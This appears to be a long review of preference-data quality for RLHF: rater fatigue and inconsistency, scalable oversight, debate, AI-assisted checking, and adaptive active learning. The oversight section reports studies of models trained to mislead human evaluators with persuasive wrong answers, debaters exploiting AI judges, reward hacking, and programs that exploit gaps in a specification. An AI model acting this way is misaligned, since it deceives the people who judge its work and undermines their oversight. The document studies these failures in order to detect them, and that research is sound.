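In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured difficulty by training models on half of a data set and testing how well they predicted the preferences in the other half. The difficulty score is the negative log of the probability the model assigns to the recorded choice. A pair scores 0.13 if the model rates the recorded winner 2 points higher than the loser, 0.69 if it rates them equally, and 2.13 if it rates the loser 2 points higher.

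Models trained on only the easier pairs did better than models trained on all the pairs. A method based on this finding raised win rates by 9 to 16 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which another model compares the answers. Larger models could use more of the difficult pairs. In one data set, the best share of the data for training rose from 64 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter model. Gao and colleagues conclude that the difficult pairs were beyond the smaller models' abilities.

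Reversing the labels on the hardest 40 per cent of pairs did not prevent the drop in performance, so most of those labels were probably not backwards. But this test can't rule out guessing, because reversing random labels produces more random labels. It also can't rule out errors in a minority of the labels. If 30 per cent were wrong, reversing all of them would make 70 per cent wrong.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, found that pairs of answers close in quality can still be useful for training. About half of the roughly 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback, a popular data set, have quality scores less than one point apart. When the team trained models with DPO on 5,000 pairs at a time, results got worse as the scores got closer. But the close pairs helped when the team trained the model to imitate the preferred answer rather than favour it over the other.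 This makes sense if both answers are good, since even a wrong label would then give the model a good answer to copy.

By contrast, *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends training on the pairs with the smallest gaps, because the model is uncertain about them. It may be using "difficult" in a different sense from Gao and colleagues, whose findings it seems to contradict. Their measure gives near-ties middling scores and gives the highest scores to pairs on which the model confidently disagrees with the label. Those disagreements can include annotators' mistakes, as with the questions written to defeat a model.

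According to Pang and colleagues, language models supplied the scores in UltraFeedback and in Argilla, the smaller data set that Gao and colleagues also used. The experiments therefore show how close pairs affect training, but not how reliably people label such pairs or how fatigue affects their labels.

### Choosing close pairs on purpose

Active learning can select preference pairs too, and some methods are designed to select close ones. *CoAct* (2026) describes a version of uncertainty sampling for pairs. *ActiveDPO* (2025) selects pairs using the implicit reward of the language model being trained. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also selects near-ties as the most informative pairs.

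As long as raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a choice between two near-tied responses is more than twice as informative about the gap between them as a choice between a clearly better and a clearly worse one. The information is P × (1 − P), where P is the probability that the rater picks the better response. This is 0.25 for a near-tie with a gap of 0.2 and 0.11 for a clear pair with a gap of 2. But if raters guess on half of the near-ties, the information from each near-tie choice falls to 0.06. Once they guess on more than about a third, clear pairs become more informative. A selection rule that doesn't account for guessing could spend most of its budget on the least informative ratings.

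Experiments with automatic judges suggest that active selection may not be worth the effort. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared active and random selection while repeatedly training models of up to 7 billion parameters on their own answers. Active selection didn't consistently improve win rates, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Its clearest benefit was stability, as one small model lost much of its general ability in some runs with randomly selected pairs but not with actively selected ones.

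The method picked prompts on which the model was uncertain, then chose the answers with the largest difference in implicit reward, so it did not test near-ties. With human raters, a rule like that might avoid some of the guessing that near-ties cause.

### Inconsistent raters and harm ratings

Some ratings may not reflect any preference. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often answer without holding an opinion, or make one up on the spot. One person in its data rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

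The team examined how inconsistent raters affect combined judgements in PluriHarms, a data set in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. It sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme

inconsistency = variance of ratings within the theme / expected variance for a random set of the same rater's ratings

Filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts and shifted mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100.

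The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. If both halves supplied the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

To determine the verdicts, the team repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and checked whether most of them rated it above 50. Compared with draws from all raters, the verdict flipped for 17 prompts when the team used only the consistent half and for 11 when it used only the inconsistent half. These 28 flips are 18.6 per cent of about 150 prompts, so the headline figure may combine both comparisons. Removing half the raters at random would also flip some verdicts, since the result for a prompt near the threshold can depend on which raters are drawn.

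The measure may also count careful raters as inconsistent. Suppose a theme contains five prompts of increasing severity. A rater who scores them 10, 30, 50, 80 and 100 has a much higher variance than one who scores them all between 85 and 95, but may just be distinguishing mild requests from dangerous ones. The first rater's average harm rating is also lower, which could explain part of the link between inconsistency and leniency.

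Ghafouri and colleagues' point still matters for projects that collect ratings in rounds. If inconsistent raters tend to be lenient, their errors don't cancel out, so a change in who does the rating can change the verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether filtering produces a better reward model.

### A hypothesis about raters under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that a rater's condition during the work, such as distress after reading disturbing material, changes which answers they prefer. Their formula lets every score depend on the rater's state, s:

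P(A preferred to B in state s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A in s − score of B in s))

The reward model learns from a mixture of states. If a fraction f of the ratings come from raters in an altered state, and that state changes the probability of preferring A by δ, then

average probability = normal probability + f × δ

Suppose A and B are normally equally popular. If a fifth of the ratings come from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of choosing A by 15 percentage points, the share of ratings favouring A rises from 50 to 53 per cent. The reward model would then score A about 0.12 higher than B. Further training can magnify this preference. In an idealised version of the usual training method, the odds of producing A instead of B are multiplied by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. The factor is 1.13 if λ is 1 and 3.3 if λ is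 0.1.

Collecting more ratings under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift. If the strain affects everyone at a company, the ratings also contain less information than the same number of independent ratings would. With groups of 200 raters and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters provide only about as much information as 48 independent ones.

The same formula can describe fatigue. If raters are tired for half their ratings, and tiredness halves their sensitivity, they would choose the better answer in a pair with a gap of 2 81 per cent of the time instead of 88. The reward model would learn a gap of 1.4.

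Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and a plan for an audit, but present no data from raters. Their values for f, δ and the correlation are illustrative. They cite public evidence of strain mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and acknowledge that there is little evidence about people who rank answers. They predict that raters who have seen more distressing content will increasingly prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support, but say that only companies have the records to test this.

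The proposed pilot study would look for that style in the answers of three public versions of one model. It could not show that strained raters caused the style, partly because GPT-4o, a language model, supplied preference ratings used to train the model being studied.

### Records that would separate the causes

Labelling accuracy can fall because the answers are closer in quality or because the raters are tired. To tell these causes apart, a project needs to record who rated each pair, when, how long it took and which models wrote the answers. Several people should rate some of the same pairs, and some old pairs should be repeated in later rounds as anchor items.

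| Record | If the answers are more alike | If the raters are tired |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps and rater identities | Agreement changes between rounds, but not during a session | Agreement falls during a session and recovers after a break |
| Versions of the models | Agreement drops when a new version arrives | Agreement falls late in sessions for every version |
| Time on each pair and time since the last break | Close pairs take longer at any point in the session | Times become longer, shorter or more erratic late in the session |
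| Old pairs repeated in later rounds | Choices on old pairs stay the same | Choices on old pairs become less consistent, mainly late in sessions |

The old pairs should include some in which one answer is clearly better, because tiredness is easier to detect on those. If tiredness halves a rater's sensitivity, the rater's rate of choosing the better answer falls from 88 to 73 per cent at a quality gap of 2, but only from 55 to 52.5 per cent at a gap of 0.2. Detecting the drop would take about 110 ratings early and another 110 late with the clear pairs, compared with about 6,300 each time with the close ones.

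Response times alone can be misleading. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) looked for fatigue by logging, in sequence, how long each person spent on 60 pairs of stories. Typical times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The researchers kept one very fast rater, partly because this person's pace was steady, but a person can also guess at a steady pace. In MultiPref, a preference data set with 227 crowd workers, *ResponseRank* (2025) found that response times were not a useful guide to preference strength. The paper suggests this may be because the workers also had to explain their choices and rate separate qualities.

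The order of a rater's choices can reveal habits. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, the average length of runs of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches, as agreement fell. A project that compares answers can randomly place each one on the left or right, so that long runs of "left" can't come from the answers themselves. However, a constant habit would seem to grow as the models' answers converged. A rater with a slight preference for the left, worth 0.4 points, would pick it 54 per cent of the time when the answers differ by 2 points and 60 per cent of the time when they are equal.

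Few public data sets have the records needed to track how raters' accuracy changes. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the more widely used ones lack repeated items and information about time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, however, describe timestamps as often available, though they find rater identities unreliable and time on task, breaks and workload usually missing. Anthropic's public helpfulness data consist of chosen and rejected conversations, without rater identities or times. UltraFeedback can't be used to study human accuracy because its scores come from language models. PRISM, the source of the greeting that one person rated three times, does contain repeats by the same people. By comparison, the CIFAR-10H image labels come with the order of the answers, response times and ten attention checks per person.

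Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 per cent of 10,000 ratings, at 50 cents each, would add only $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to spot someone who answers at random but too few to track changes in one rater's consistency from round to round. A rater who gives the same answer on 15 of 20 repeats could plausibly have a long-run consistency anywhere from 53 to 89 per cent.

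## Human oversight when answers are hard to check

Raters who can't tell two answers apart add noise to the training data, but raters who consistently prefer convincing wrong answers do more harm, because the model learns to give more of them. This is the main worry about oversight loops, in which developers repeatedly use people's judgements of a system's outputs to correct or train it. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors.

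### The argument and its weak points

The worry combines four claims:

1. Oversight works only if people's judgements are mostly correct.
2. As systems improve, their outputs become harder to judge.
3. Training makes a system produce more of whatever its judges approve.
4. Training therefore reinforces the mistakes that judges consistently make.

Individual judgements don't need to be very accurate if their mistakes are random, because a majority vote cancels those mistakes out. But a vote can't correct mistakes that most judges make on the same items.

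Better systems might also be easier to judge, since they may explain their answers more clearly and can help people find errors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but were also better critics. It is uncertain whether this help keeps pace with the difficulty of judging their answers. The paper also cites tests of four oversight games, and in all four, oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. The reading questions written to defeat a model fit this pattern, as people scored lowest on those the strongest model got wrong.

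Developers can train models on signals besides human approval, such as another model's judgments. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), training models to debate in front of an AI judge made them less likely to earn high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. But Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, cite another experiment in which this kind of training improved mathematical accuracy and also led the debaters to exploit the judge.

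The last claim, that training reinforces consistent mistakes, holds only under certain conditions. Suppose 50 per cent of a model's answers are correct, 45 per cent are clumsy mistakes and 5 per cent are persuasive mistakes. Judges approve 90 per cent of the correct answers, 10 per cent of the clumsy mistakes and 95 per cent of the persuasive ones. In a simplified version of training, each round multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its approval rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100 per cent:

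| Rounds of training | 0 | 1 | 5 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50% | 83% | 88% | 77% | 40% |
| Persuasive mistakes | 5% | 9% | 12% | 23% | 60% |
| Answers that judges approve | 54% | 84% | 91% | 91% | 93% |

Accuracy rises at first because training removes the clumsy mistakes. It then falls as persuasive mistakes replace correct answers, but approval never drops, so a developer who tracked only approval would not notice the decline.

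The decline happens because judges approve persuasive mistakes more often than correct answers. If they approved 85 per cent of persuasive mistakes instead of 95 per cent, they would still be wrong about most of them, but training would favour correct answers in the long run. The exception is questions the model can't answer correctly, for which training favours the most persuasive mistake.

### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

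Suppose each judge is right 55 per cent of the time about questions with two possible answers, and their mistakes are independent. For a majority that is right 90 per cent of the time, a project needs about

n = 1.28² × p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)² = 1.28² × 0.55 × 0.45 / 0.05² ≈ 160 votes

where p is each judge's accuracy and 1.28 is the point on a standard normal curve with 90 per cent of the area below it. If each judge is right 60 per cent of the time, about 40 votes are enough.

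Another way to see how weak such judgements are is to calculate the information in one label. If the two answers are equally likely, it is

information in bits = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A label carries about 0.007 bits of information when the judge is 55 per cent accurate and 0.53 bits when the judge is 90 per cent accurate, so one label from the better judge carries as much information as about 73 from the weaker one. A judge who is right 45 per cent of the time also supplies 0.007 bits per label, but only to someone who knows to reverse the answers.

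If judges share their mistakes, adding more of them may not help at all. In each column below, a single judge is right 55 per cent of the time:

| Judges voting | Independent mistakes | All judges wrong on the same questions | Half the questions mislead most judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 11 | 63% | 55% | 51% |
| 161 | 90% | 55% | 50% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 55% | 50% |

In the last column, each judge gets 90 per cent of the easy questions right and 20 per cent of the misleading ones. A large panel is nearly always right about the easy questions and nearly always wrong about the misleading ones, so adding judges lowers the panel's accuracy.

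People's mistakes overlap in practice. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked crowd workers to fact-check 1,918 sentences from Gemini, Google's language model. Individual workers were right 75.1 per cent of the time, and a majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6 per cent of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority vote of five equally accurate workers would have been right about 90 per cent of the time, and a vote of just three would have reached 84 per cent.

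Replacing people with a panel of AI judges doesn't remove the problem. *SynthAVE* (2026) estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth with the formula

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' mistakes. Its 21 AI judges had a correlation of 0.36, which made them worth only about 2.6 independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges were worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to share fewer than one such mistake.

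In *SynthAVE*, mistakes were less correlated between models from different families (0.34) than within a family (0.53), so mixing families helps somewhat. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that changing the model family or prompt style did not eliminate shared errors. It estimated that ten AI judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

If the correlation between judges' votes is ρ, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent votes. A correlation of just 0.01 sets the limit at 100, which is too few for a panel of judges who are each 55 per cent accurate to reach 90 per cent accuracy.

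### Evaluators before and after a model's training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on whether training makes mistakes more persuasive. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model with a reward based on human judgements.

In a reading task, 35 evaluators saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for the answer it chose. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after the model's training without knowing which were which. The team ran the reading task with two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general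 preference ratings.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs they approved | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |
| Increase in approval of all outputs | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. The evaluators' mistakes are unlikely to be due to less effort. They used the full three minutes in both versions of the reading task, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds instead of 540). An error rate of 58.5 per cent is also worse than guessing between two answers, which suggests that the arguments led people to the wrong one.

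The trained model backed its wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The programming reward came from automated tests rather than from people. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. The programming result therefore shows what can happen when a reward imitates people's limited testing.

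Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found that the training code cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of the reading questions were unanswerable from the text the model received. They also found that the reward model didn't see the stories at all, so it could reward an answer only for sounding right.

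Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, but gave both models the full stories, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent after training in the original study. They didn't repeat the evaluations by people or the training in the other two set-ups.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. The team says that many developers have to shorten long texts, and that a reward model that isn't given the story resembles a person who has no time to check a long source.

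The critique doesn't change the finding that people approved more wrong answers after training. But the reading task mostly tested the exceptional case in which the model can't find the right answer and the judge can't check it. Even then, the effect may depend on the model. When Chandna and colleagues shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

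### Judging a debate between two models

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. Supporters hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one system argues for an answer that may be right or wrong.

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. About half began with a false belief about the topic. In the debate condition, participants chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers also combined participants' answers by voting.

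| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, individual judges | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but individual judges were still right only 57.6 per cent of the time. Judging from the percentages, there were about 92 judges, too few to distinguish this accuracy from chance. A label with that accuracy carries about 0.017 bits of information. The debate group also started ten percentage points below the consultancy group, so some of its gain may be regression to the mean. In a separate condition, discussing the debate in a group did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it.

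Of the judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75 per cent were correct, compared with 61 per cent of all judgements. Judges were therefore still overconfident by at least ten points in these cases, and a project that kept only these high-confidence judgements would discard nearly three quarters of the total.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about Covid-19 and 34 sceptics. Accuracy on factual claims rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with consultancy. People who started with the right answer changed their minds about half the time when a consultant argued for a false one.

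Debate also improved calibration. The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (lower is better), was 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with consultancy. Someone who always reported 50 per cent confidence would score 0.25, better than the people who heard from a consultant.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), AI judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. This is encouraging for using debate in an oversight loop, though human judges may respond differently.

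Debate also depends on the judge's attention. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), some human judges who got the answer wrong had missed a clear argument from the honest side or stopped after a single round, which tired judges might do more often. Others had followed a false intuition that the dishonest debater appealed to. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that a debater could learn to exploit such a weakness.

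### Checking answers with an AI assistant

An AI assistant can make people more accurate just by giving them correct answers to copy, but it improves oversight only if it helps them notice when the AI is wrong.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave more than 420 people questions on topics including specialist knowledge, long documents and deception. The AI model was right on 68.9 per cent of questions, and the human raters' majority answer was right on 49.9 per cent. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent. Using the AI's and the raters' confidence to decide which questions to send to people raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone, a gain too small to distinguish from chance in this study.

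Xu and colleagues and Jain and colleagues both tested assistance on items where the AI was least confident, and split the results by whether it was right:

| What people saw | Change in accuracy where the AI was right | Change where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's two likeliest answers, with explanations (Xu and colleagues) | +17.4 points | +5.3 points (could be chance) |
| Search results and quotations (Jain and colleagues) | +8.0 points | +2.5 points (could be chance) |
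| Search results, quotations, and the AI's reasoning and verdict (Jain and colleagues) | About +15 points | Significant fall |

None of these forms of help clearly improved people's ability to catch the AI's mistakes. Showing only search results and quotations did no measurable harm, and it was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy in Jain and colleagues' comparison. When they used the AI's verdict for the sentences it was confident about and the majority vote of people with this help for the rest, accuracy was 91.3 per cent, compared with 87.7 per cent for the AI alone.

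In Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' *Confirmation bias* (2025), 192 people each answered four questions about law, medicine and an invented language after talking to a model. The team chose the questions so that the model's answer was right on three of the four. People's accuracy rose from about 55 to 71 per cent, but they would have scored 75 per cent by always copying the model. Reading arguments for both answers made them more accurate where the model was wrong, but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. In a second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong.

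Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people with an AI assistant did better than both unaided people and the AI alone. They concluded that the people probably knew some things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

Experts can overlook an AI's mistakes too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They rejected 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct ratings. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity was 1.1 and their bias 0.7, so they could partly tell correct ratings from wrong ones but were reluctant to object.

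*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reported better results in a legal task. Reviewers working alone were less accurate than the assistant on every requirement they checked, but reviewers using the assistant were generally more accurate than either alone. Wrong recommendations misled some reviewers, but the gains from correct ones were larger than these losses.

Another approach is to have people judge criticisms of an answer instead of the answer itself. Jain and colleagues describe a study of CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise other models' work. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) has people judge criticisms of criticisms. It reports that this helped, perhaps because each level shifts attention from details to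 general principles.

### Studies that return to the same judges

Few of these experiments show how judges change with experience. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people over four weeks. In three sessions, participants judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot raised their accuracy by about 21 points while they were using it, but their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3 points lower in week four than at the start.

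The decline was almost entirely on fake items. Accuracy on real items stayed about the same, whereas it should have risen if people had just become more inclined to answer "real". At the start of each session, before anyone used the chatbot, accuracy fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be due to chance. This partial recovery between sessions suggests tiredness or short-term dependence on the chatbot more than a lasting loss of skill. However, everyone used the chatbot, so the study can't show whether the same people would have declined without it.

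Jain and colleagues recruited from the same pool of workers in several waves. Unaided accuracy rose from 75.1 per cent in the first wave to 82.7 per cent in the last. They attribute this to practice, but more accurate workers may also have been more likely to return, as with the volunteers who labelled pressed plants. By the last wave, search results and quotations no longer helped, and adding the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate.

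Two studies of misleading media also found that people's accuracy changed over time. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), people judged the same deepfake videos twice, and repeated exposure with corrective feedback raised their accuracy from 63.3 to 68.0 per cent. Some of this gain may come from remembering particular videos. In *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026), people seemed to get better at recognising AI-written text early in a session, but their accuracy on fake news declined with long exposure.

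None of these studies trained a model on people's judgements and then gave its new answers to the same people. Wen and colleagues compared outputs before and after one period of training, and each participant in Carro and colleagues' study judged a single debate. The experiments test separate steps of the oversight loop, so the claim that errors build up over many rounds still rests mostly on theory.

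### Proofs that a computer can check

Some answers are hard to find and tedious for people to check, but a computer can check them easily. For example, language models now solve open problems in mathematics, and they can write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them.

In a language like Lean, the statement and every step of the proof follow strict rules, and a program checks whether each step follows from earlier ones. The program checks the ten-thousandth step the same way as the first, so the result doesn't depend on a rater's stamina. A persuasive explanation doesn't affect the result either, which removes the incentive to mislead the judge about the steps.

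People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose a developer asks for a sorting program and a proof that its output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the developer also has to require the output to contain the same items as the input. If reviewers tend to overlook such gaps, training could reinforce programs that exploit them. However, a short statement is usually much easier to review than a long proof.

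Most tasks allow only a partial check or none:

| Task | What a computer can check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Every step | Whether the formal statement matches the problem |
| Program with a formal specification | Whether a proof that the program meets it is valid | Whether the specification leaves anything out |
| Program with ordinary tests | Its behaviour on the tested inputs | Its behaviour on other inputs |
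| Factual claim | Whether a quotation appears in the source | Whether the source is reliable and supports the claim |
| Preference between two good answers | Little beyond length and format | Which answer is better |

Xu and colleagues name several safety tasks that lack clearly verifiable solutions, including detecting subtle deception, deciding whether a model's behaviour fits human values, and evaluating the long-term effects of an AI system's actions. On the deception items in their study, the AI's confidence did not predict whether it was right, so a project couldn't use confidence to decide which cases people should examine.

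## Methods that adapt to changing annotators

Herde and colleagues compare about 60 active learning strategies that drop at least one of the field's usual assumptions, such as that annotators are always right. In their notation, a label depends on the person, the query and the time, so the same person may label the same item differently at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. A project can respond by choosing queries that people find easier, asking someone else, or changing when and how people work.

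### Choosing questions people can answer

Suppose a robot has to learn how fast its owner wants it to move, anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. Asking whether 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second is better would rule out half the possible speeds if the owner answered correctly. But the two speeds look the same, so the answer would be close to a coin toss. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, use this example to argue that a robot should consider how hard a question is for the person. Their rule selects the question with the highest expected information:

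expected information = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's expected uncertainty when answering

Both uncertainties are entropies, measured in bits. A question with two equally likely answers has an entropy of 1 bit, and one with a certain answer has an entropy of 0. In the first three rows of this table, half of the robot's hypotheses about its owner favour movement A and the other half favour B:

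| Question | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical movements | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Similar movements (person picks the better one 60% of the time) | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Clearly different movements (90%) | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Every hypothesis predicts A with 99% probability | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

Uncertainty sampling would rate the first three questions equally, because the robot can't predict the answer to any of them. The last question is easy for the person but useless, since the robot can already predict the answer.

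Bıyık and colleagues compared their rule with volume removal, a popular method that selects the question expected to rule out the most hypotheses. They proved that a question comparing two identical movements gets the highest possible score under volume removal. Volume removal still works fairly well in practice because the search usually ends at a different question.

In simulations of four robot tasks, the new rule learned faster than volume removal and led to fewer wrong answers. The team then tested both rules with 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people with a real robot. Each participant answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, so practice and tiredness should have affected both rules about equally. People found the new rule's questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the movements the robot learned from those questions.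 Thirty questions per person are too few to show how the new rule would perform over weeks of labelling.

The rule has the same form as EDIG, the confidence-based rule in the email study, but it calculates the person's uncertainty from a model of how people choose. People therefore can't mislead it by overstating their confidence. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that it can still go wrong if the model is inaccurate. Suppose the model predicts that someone will pick the better movement 88 per cent of the time, so each answer should provide 0.47 bits of information. If tiredness lowers their accuracy to 73 per cent, each answer provides only 0.16 bits, but the rule will keep selecting questions as if the person were rested.

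Favouring answerable questions can also leave gaps in the training data. If annotators can't recognise a leak when the subject line looks harmless, the rule will stop selecting such emails, and the model won't learn to detect those leaks. A project should check which items the rule avoids and find another way to label some of them. At the company in the email study, the team with higher clearance could have labelled these emails by reading the full messages.

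### Tracking accuracy from one label to the next

To notice that someone is getting tired, a project needs an estimate of their accuracy that changes over time. Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider (2010), in *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy*, update such an estimate at every step and use it to decide whom to ask. Their method is a variant of the particle filter, which represents an unknown quantity by many weighted guesses. A simple filter for accuracy could assume that

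accuracy now = accuracy at the previous step + a small random change

and work as follows:

1. Start with several possible accuracies, all with the same weight.
2. After a correct label, multiply each weight by the accuracy it belongs to. After a wrong label, multiply it by one minus that accuracy.
3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 100 per cent.
4. Shift each possible accuracy by a small random amount, then repeat from step 2.

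With only three guesses, one label changes the weights like this:

| Possible accuracy | Weight at the start | After a correct label | After a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33% | 27% | 53% |
| 75% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 90% | 33% | 40% | 13% |
| Weighted average accuracy | 75% | 77% | 69% |

The random shifts in step 4 stop a long record from hiding a recent decline. Someone who got 90 of their first 100 labels right and 5 of the next 10 would still have an average accuracy of 86 per cent. Larger shifts make the estimate respond faster but also make it noisier.

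When there is no answer key, the filter can use other annotators' labels. Suppose two other annotators are each 80 per cent accurate and make independent mistakes on two equally common classes. When they agree, they are right 94 per cent of the time. If the annotator disagrees with both, the filter's estimate of the annotator's accuracy falls from 75 to 70 per cent, almost as much as it would after a known mistake.

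Donmez and colleagues report that their method tracked annotators' true accuracy quite well without gold labels. It also predicted the correct labels significantly better than a majority vote of all annotators, and needed fewer labels. Any method that relies on comparing annotators with one another can still miss a change they all share.

A falling estimate can also mean that the queries are getting harder. This matters for deciding whether an annotator needs a break, but it may not matter for deciding who should label the next query, as long as that query resembles the recent ones.

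### Deciding when to rely on the expert

In learning to defer, a model either decides a case itself or passes it to a human expert. Most versions treat the expert's accuracy as constant over time. Mou and colleagues let it change, and defer to the expert if

P(expert is correct on this item at time t) ≥ P(model's most likely class is correct)

For example, if the model's confidence in its answer is 85 per cent, it should defer to an expert who is 95 per cent accurate in the morning but keep the case if the expert's accuracy has dropped to 75 per cent by the evening. If the expert were always more accurate than the model, or always less accurate, tracking the time would not change the decision.

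Mou and colleagues built two versions. One learns a separate deferral setting for each of 50 positions in a session. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one item to the next and receives feedback on whether the expert was right about the last deferred item.

They tested both on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real CIFAR-10H annotators. They also replayed the annotators' real answers. The results for the recurrent version were:

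| | Sharp decline late in the session | Brief lapse, then recovery | Slow start and a later decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with ordinary deferral, simulated expert | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Accuracy with time-dependent deferral, simulated expert | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Gain, simulated expert | 3.3 points | 2.2 points | 0.9 points |
| Gain, real answers | 3.8 points | 1.8 points | 0.8 points |
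| 95% interval for the gain with real answers | 1.7 to 6.0 | 0.5 to 3.3 | −0.3 to 1.9 |

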